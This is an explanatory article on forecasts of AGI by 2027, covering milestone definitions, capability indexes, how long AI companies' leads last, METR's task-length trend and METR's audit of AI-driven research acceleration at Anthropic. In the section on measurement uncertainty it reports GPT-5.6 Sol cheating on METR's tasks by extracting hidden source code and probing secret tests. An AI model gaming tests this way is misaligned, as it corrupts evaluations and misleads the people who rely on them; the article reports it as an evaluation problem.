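# Forecasts of AGI by 2027 and How Long AI Companies' Leads Last

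## What the forecasts mean by AGI and by a lead

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some people who build and study AI expect it by the end of 2027. A second prediction is that no company competing to build AGI will keep a lead for long, because rivals will soon match its best model.

As of December 2026, the first prediction has less than thirteen months left to come true, and the second can be tested again with almost every major release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists thirteen models that set a new record on its capability index between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. The scores of later models show how long rivals took to match each record. But both predictions are loosely worded. "AGI by 2027" can refer to events of very different difficulty, and the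 same lead can be measured as one month or seven.

### Several events under one name

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. The AI academics who responded gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, even though the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent.

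Three of the milestones in the table below come from this group, which drew up an early version of the list in the *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario AI 2027. The term "powerful AI" comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The milestones are listed from easiest to hardest, and the tasks are illustrations.

| Milestone | Threshold | A task that the milestone above it need not manage |
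|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather keep it for coding than keep its human software engineers | (Starting point) Write, test and repair all the code for an experiment that a human designed |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI | Pick, from a hundred possible experiments, the few that deserve the computing power |
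| AGI | Matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work | Take over the job of an accountant or a contract lawyer |
| Powerful AI | Nobel-winner level in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, runs in millions of copies | Conceive a line of biological research that could win a Nobel Prize |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Beat the best radiologists at reading scans, even if vision is where AI is weakest |

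The middle of this order is uncertain because either a SAR or AGI could come first. A SAR has to equal the best humans but only in AI research, while AGI has to equal skilled humans at nearly everything. The ends of the order are more certain, since a system that beats top experts at virtually everything also beats them at AI research, if cost is ignored.

The AI Futures Project has written tests for its three milestones that are more exact than the short definitions. Each test is based on what the system would do if someone dropped it into the present day. An AC must get as much coding done, using 5% of a company's computing power, as the company's whole human coding staff would without AI. A SAR must pass that test and also show, using another 1% of the computing power, as much "research taste" as a staff on which every researcher was as good as the best one. Research taste is skill at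 setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely, though not necessarily all at the same time.

The group has changed these thresholds. In 2025, its SAR had to match what a company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The current definition drops both multipliers, so a 2025 forecast of when SAR will arrive and one from late 2026 refer to different capabilities.

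AC and SAR are also hard to verify, because they depend on what a company would prefer, and no company is likely to dismiss its engineers to find out. Surveys give a rough substitute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. For an AC, the corresponding answer would be all of the software engineers. The comparison is loose because research teams do more than write code, but it puts OpenAI well short of the first milestone in the table, even though its staff already value the tools highly.

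Whether a forecast predicts AGI by 2027 depends on the milestone, even for the same forecaster on the same day. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), called a SAR likely in 2027 but gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. It therefore predicts AGI by 2027 if AGI means a SAR, but puts the odds at roughly even if AGI means TED-AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, considered the same evidence and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These two forecasts disagree about the same event, but many apparent disagreements arise because forecasters mean different events. For example, the title of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "AGI" where Anthropic wrote "powerful AI",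 and Redwood had to write a more precise version of the prediction before anyone could show it to be true or false.

### The most likely year and the even-odds year

A usable forecast includes an event, a date and a probability, and often a condition. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, for instance, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies deliberately slowed it substantially in 2027 and no SAR appeared, the forecast would not have failed.

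Confusion also comes from two different summaries of the same forecast. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Here is an invented forecaster's view of when AGI will arrive:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26% | 26% |
| 2028 | 16% | 42% |
| 2029 | 12% | 54% |
| 2030 | 9% | 63% |
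| 2031 | 7% | 70% |
| 2032 | 5% | 75% |
| After 2032, or never | 25%, spread thinly over many years | |

The mode is 2027, the year with the highest chance. The median is 2029, the year in which the running total first passes 50%. Someone with this view could honestly name 2027 as the most likely year for AGI while thinking there is a 74% chance that 2027 will pass without it.

If 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining 74 points become the whole distribution, which means dividing each year's figure by 0.74. Half of 74 is 37, and the figures for 2028, 2029 and 2030 add up to 37 (16 + 12 + 9), so the median moves to the end of 2030. A forecaster's median date can therefore become more than a year later even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

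Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. When the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, its authors' medians for fully automated coding were later than the year in its title, at 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2030 for Eli Lifland. The AI Futures Project reported that by December 2025 Lifland gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. His median is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date. The milestone can arrive only so soon but could be delayed almost indefinitely, so the long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode.

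### One scale for models that took different tests

Leads are hard to measure because developers report different benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), old benchmarks become too easy to tell good models apart, and few models have been tested on all of them. Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which borrows from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. Half marks on a hard exam indicate a stronger student than half marks on an easy one, and examiners can tell which exam was harder from the scores of students who took both.

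Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model at 140, the difference C − D is −5.4, and the formula gives 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, though over a narrower range.

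Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. It does not use a model's release date, maker or size. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about a model's capability.

The formula determines only the relative distances between models. Adding ten to every C and D changes no expected score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. It cautions that a value means nothing in isolation, that the scale has no maximum, and that scores shift as new results come in. These shifts can be large enough to matter. Meta's Muse Spark stood at 155.1 in the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026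 and at 152.6 in a later table.

The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Another analysis by Epoch AI finds that the pace changed in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. At either recent rate, one month of progress at the frontier (the highest capability that any model has reached) equals about 1.2 points. That pace may not hold for all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the speed-up in measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where developers can train models hardest because a computer can check the answers.

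No ECI score corresponds to AGI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI's office to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard expected of an employee. The index is much better suited to comparing models.

### Three measures of a lead

The simplest measure of a lead is the difference in index points. The other two are lengths of time. In the essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls them the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

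There are three different answers to how far open-weight models were behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in the winter of 2024–25. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on their own machines, whereas o1 was available only through OpenAI's services. Epoch AI's data date o1 to 17 December 2024, with a score of 142.7. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored 139.7.

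R1 scored 139.7, 3 points below o1's 142.7. The backward-looking gap runs from the day the frontier first reached R1's score to R1's release. The previous record, o1-mini's 136.6, was too low, so that day was o1's release, 34 days before R1's. The forward-looking gap runs from o1's release to the day an open-weight model first passed o1's score. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so on 25 July 2025 with 144.8, a little over seven months after o1. Open-weight models were therefore 3 points, one month or seven months behind, depending on the measure. The gap also depends on which developer is treated as the follower. DeepSeek's own first model above o1's score in these data came out on 29 September 2025, more than nine months after o1.

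The one-month figure depends partly on when models happened to be released. The frontier moves in jumps, and o1 passed R1's level in a single release. Counting from o1-mini, the last record-setting model below R1's level, would make the backward-looking gap just over four months. To account for this, scaling01 reports the gap counted both ways and compares smooth trend lines fitted to each side's releases.

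Converting points into months has a similar problem. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months. The gap in months was shorter because the frontier was advancing faster than usual that winter.

Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap is unknown until the follower catches up. But the claim that no company keeps a lead for long is about the forward-looking gap, and a short backward-looking gap does not establish it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the backward-looking measure to a different index and gives the same warning, with an example from June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on that index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier,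 but the best closed model had already reached 60.

The model with the highest overall score can also trail in a particular area. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Anthropic's model led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so these models may be further behind than their scores suggest.

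All these figures count from public release, but companies have their models earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 points out that its employees had had access to a version since 24 February. Counting from the earlier date would add six weeks to any lead the model gave the company.

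## METR's task-length trend and the dates it implies

One of the best-known charts in AI shows how long a task the leading models can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. The length that models can manage has been doubling every few months. If the doubling continues, models will complete month-long software tasks in 2027 or 2028. The trend is among the main evidence for early AGI, and the AI Futures Project uses it in its forecasting model. But the trend is much better supported than the inference from month-long software tasks to AGI.

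### How METR measures task length

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Another task, making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast, takes eight hours.

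Skilled professionals with about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks while being timed. A task's length is the average (geometric mean) time taken by those who succeeded, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Next, each AI model attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. It has the same form as the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but gives the chance of success, p, and uses the logarithm of the task's length, t, as the difficulty:

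p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

For each model, the fit determines the slope β and h, the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon five times shorter, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task.

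A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and results vary widely from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

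### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the line, they expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But o3 was well above the line, which suggested that horizons had begun to double faster in 2024.

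In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many that take eight hours or longer. The new version supported the suspicion:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. Switching to the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. But the speed-up after 2024 appears with both sets.

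It also fits the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

METR's estimates for the leading models since then are below. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are from the January 2026 revision.

| Model | METR's first estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% interval, or remark |
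|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Measured with longer tasks |

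The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

That is faster than at least one careful forecaster expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, describes an earlier prediction for the end of that year. The 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The actual result, a working week of about 40 hours, was near the forecaster's 80th percentile and came a month before the end of the year.

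### Why the recent figures are so uncertain

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little to limit the estimate from above. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it estimated the lengths of the others.

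These errors affect the trend less than they affect any single model's estimated horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the trend's slope changes little. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the doubling time more than the individual horizons.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded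 from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Some critics doubt the task-length scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons rose through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the apparent progress in those years may be an artefact of the scale. This objection doesn't apply to progress from o1 onwards.

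*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, because each extra task a new model solves raises its horizon by a roughly constant factor. This is a fair warning about the longest tasks, where a handful of them can move an estimate by many hours. But the curve does not determine how soon a new model will solve the next task, so the line would have flattened if progress had stalled.

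### The date of a month-long horizon

If the doubling time is constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. The time needed to reach a horizon H is then d · log2(H/H0).

Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. At METR's latest rate of four months per doubling, horizons would reach that length in 15 months, around May 2027. At the old rate of seven months, they would take nearly 27 months, until around May 2028. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 instead leaves just over two doublings, which would end in mid-2027 at the latest rate and in early 2028 at the old one.

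The implied date depends on the starting point as well as the doubling rate. If task length doubles every four months, starting from the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval (5 hours) gives October 2027, and starting from the upper end (66 hours) gives July 2026.

The required success rate matters even more. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, reaching a month-long horizon at 80% success takes another 2.3 doublings. That delays the date from May 2027 to February 2028 at the faster rate, and from May 2028 to autumn 2029 at the slower one. So the trend reaches a month-long horizon in 2027 only at the faster rate, and only if a 50% success rate is enough.

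### Does the trend bend upward?

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect it to shrink, which would make growth faster than exponential. One argument is that a model able to notice and fix all its own mistakes could keep working indefinitely, so at some point each doubling must become easier than the one before. Another is that AI speeds up the research that improves it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, in a separate study of Anthropic, estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

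A small upward bend in the trend would affect later dates much more than early ones. Suppose the first doubling after February 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The month-long horizon then arrives after 13 months instead of 15, but a horizon of a working year (about 2,000 hours) arrives after 22 months instead of 30, in late 2027 rather than the summer of 2028.

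It is unclear from the data whether the trend is departing from a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. In 2025, METR found that a straight line fitted far better than a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test on four measures (its own index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score, and a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML). It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

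Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines predicted those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. That pattern suggests a single speedup around 2024, after which the doubling time could be constant. But several curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

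WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have recently trained them under different conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

### From month-long tasks to AGI

A month-long horizon on METR's tasks would not amount to AGI, because the tasks cover a small part of cognitive work and are tidier than most of it. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such contrived tasks, timed on a small and unrepresentative group of people, show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts part of this criticism and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

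Kwa and colleagues tested one version of the objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. If that holds in general, messiness delays AGI by a fixed number of doublings but does not prevent it.

How easily a model can check its own work seems to matter more. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected four times. The models can write tests and revise the program until it passes, so an occasional bad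 decision does little harm.

Greenblatt tried this on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of human guidance at the start, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On a research task that depended on choosing good ideas, they did between a few days and a little over a week of work. Greenblatt also thinks horizons at 90% reliability are much shorter, even on tasks that are easy to check.

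METR's November update found the same weakness in judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research directors and managers do this kind of work all the time, and AGI would have to do it too.

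Data from inside the companies also point to a large gap. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons Naam extrapolates from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Much of this gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor four hours might therefore take an employee 13 to 48 minutes. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. If that continues,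 the gap will widen, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast dates won't correct for it. Five months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend, but they cover the work that matters most for AI research.

Even someone who believes in the trend has to add some time between a month-long horizon and AGI. A commenter in *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* added two years to the date of month-long tasks for the remaining steps, which gave 2029. Adding two years to May 2027 gives the same answer today. Greenblatt believed that models had already passed a month on one class of tasks. That finding nearly doubled Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, but only to a little under 30%.

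## METR's measurement of research speed inside Anthropic

If AI is speeding up the research that improves it, a month-long horizon will arrive sooner than a constant doubling time implies. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies keep their best models, experiments and computing budgets private. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine much of this material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference. The public evidence is much stronger for the first conclusion than for the second.

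### What METR examined

METR investigated whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reproduces METR's list of the data it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.) The list includes benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, code output, staff surveys and the company's spending on its own AI agents.

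The benchmark scores covered unreleased models as well as public ones. Three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and had the right to redact anything non-public from the published version. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

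### About twice the old pace

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

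The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the scores under one method of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is therefore less precise than the interval, putting the figure at about 2, though METR would not be very surprised by 1.3 or 3.

When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the recent rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make a trend that combines all the developers' models a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

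Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a new tier above the Opus models, previously its largest. With only the public models, thezvi concedes, one could argue that scores jumped once when Mythos arrived and then rose at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores rule that out, because they keep rising faster than the old trend. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. If that is right, the company's current pace is closer to 1.6 times the old one than to 1.9, because the jump added its points only once.

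If the pace stays constant, Anthropic will make about as much progress by the end of 2027 as it would have made in 2.1 years at its old rate. With METR's low and high figures of 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, it would make 1.4 or 3.2 years' worth. The report therefore strengthens the case for AGI by 2027 but doesn't settle the question, and several forecasters moved their dates earlier in response.

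### Separating AI from computing power

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better ways to use it. Anthropic's computing power was already growing quickly before October 2025, so the old rate of improvement already reflects that growth. Compute can explain an acceleration only if it started growing faster. If the company had quadrupled its training compute every year, both before and after that date, the extra compute would have contributed about as much each year, and something else would have to explain the doubling.

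METR, which had the company's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. The remaining possible causes include new ideas, better data, more staff and AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

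New methods can speed up progress even without AI doing the research. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models, which arrived before AI could do much research. On a graph of benchmark scores, a similar advance at Anthropic would look much the same as a speedup caused by AI doing research, so the scores can't establish how much AI contributed. METR relied on interviews, surveys and internal evidence that it could not publish to assess AI's contribution.

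The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes an extra year of progress at the old pace each year, of which AI would contribute 0.8 and everything else 0.2. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. That is a large effect, but far smaller than Anthropic's employees estimate for their own work.

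### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

People may be bad at estimating this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording could influence the replies. METR's own past research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

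But even accurate reports of a 12-fold gain would not imply 12-fold progress. Uplift, the factor by which AI raises people's output, differs from the pace at which models improve, because research includes steps that don't depend on how fast people work. Suppose it takes ten days to test an idea. Staff spend five of them writing the code and analysing the results, and the experiment takes the other five to run. AI speeds up only the staff's part:

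| Uplift for staff | Staff work | Experiment | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days | 1 |
| 6-fold | 0.8 days | 5 days | 5.8 days | 1.7 |
| 12-fold | 0.4 days | 5 days | 5.4 days | 1.8 |
| 24-fold | 0.2 days | 5 days | 5.2 days | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 days | 5 days | 5 days | 2 |

The experiment is a bottleneck. The increase from 6-fold to 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported makes the whole process only about 8% faster, and no amount of uplift can more than double its original speed. That limit depends on how much of the time is staff work. If staff work took eight of the ten days, 12-fold uplift would make the process 3.75 times as fast, and the limit would be five times.

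Real research is less rigid than this. With spare computing power, a team could run several experiments at once and exceed the limit, whereas a team whose chips are already busy might gain even less than the table suggests. Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, argues that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only to a fixed maximum. A commenter calculates that this maximum would be double the original output if coding used to take half the time. So a company that produces far more code than that doesn't face a strict bottleneck. But some of the extra code probably tests ideas that nobody would have bothered with before, so it is worth less than the code people already found time to write.

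METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived. Even without such a shortage, research would not necessarily move as fast as its fastest step. If the 12-fold figure is even roughly right, most of the gain in employees' work does not carry through to model improvement.

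### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the redacted material, which includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Even the full evidence was inconclusive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team disagreed about it.

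The measurement's independence is also open to question. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that METR wanted to find an acceleration. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial one, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

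A more basic problem is that AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers a program or another model can check, and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on a growing number of them. METR does not know how far the doubling extends to less well-defined work. Naam, who found much slower progress on real tasks at OpenAI, used hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not released comparably detailed data.

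Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, for reasons METR lists. If the company would normally have gained 20 points a year instead of 15, its current rate of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast, which is close to the acceleration METR found when it included other developers.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated the models' effects in the real world. Further automation could also speed up research again. So far, AI has helped mainly as an assistant. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

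### Anthropic's reply and its safety threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes the full statement.

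The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

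METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not part of the investigation, went further and concluded from the acceleration report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

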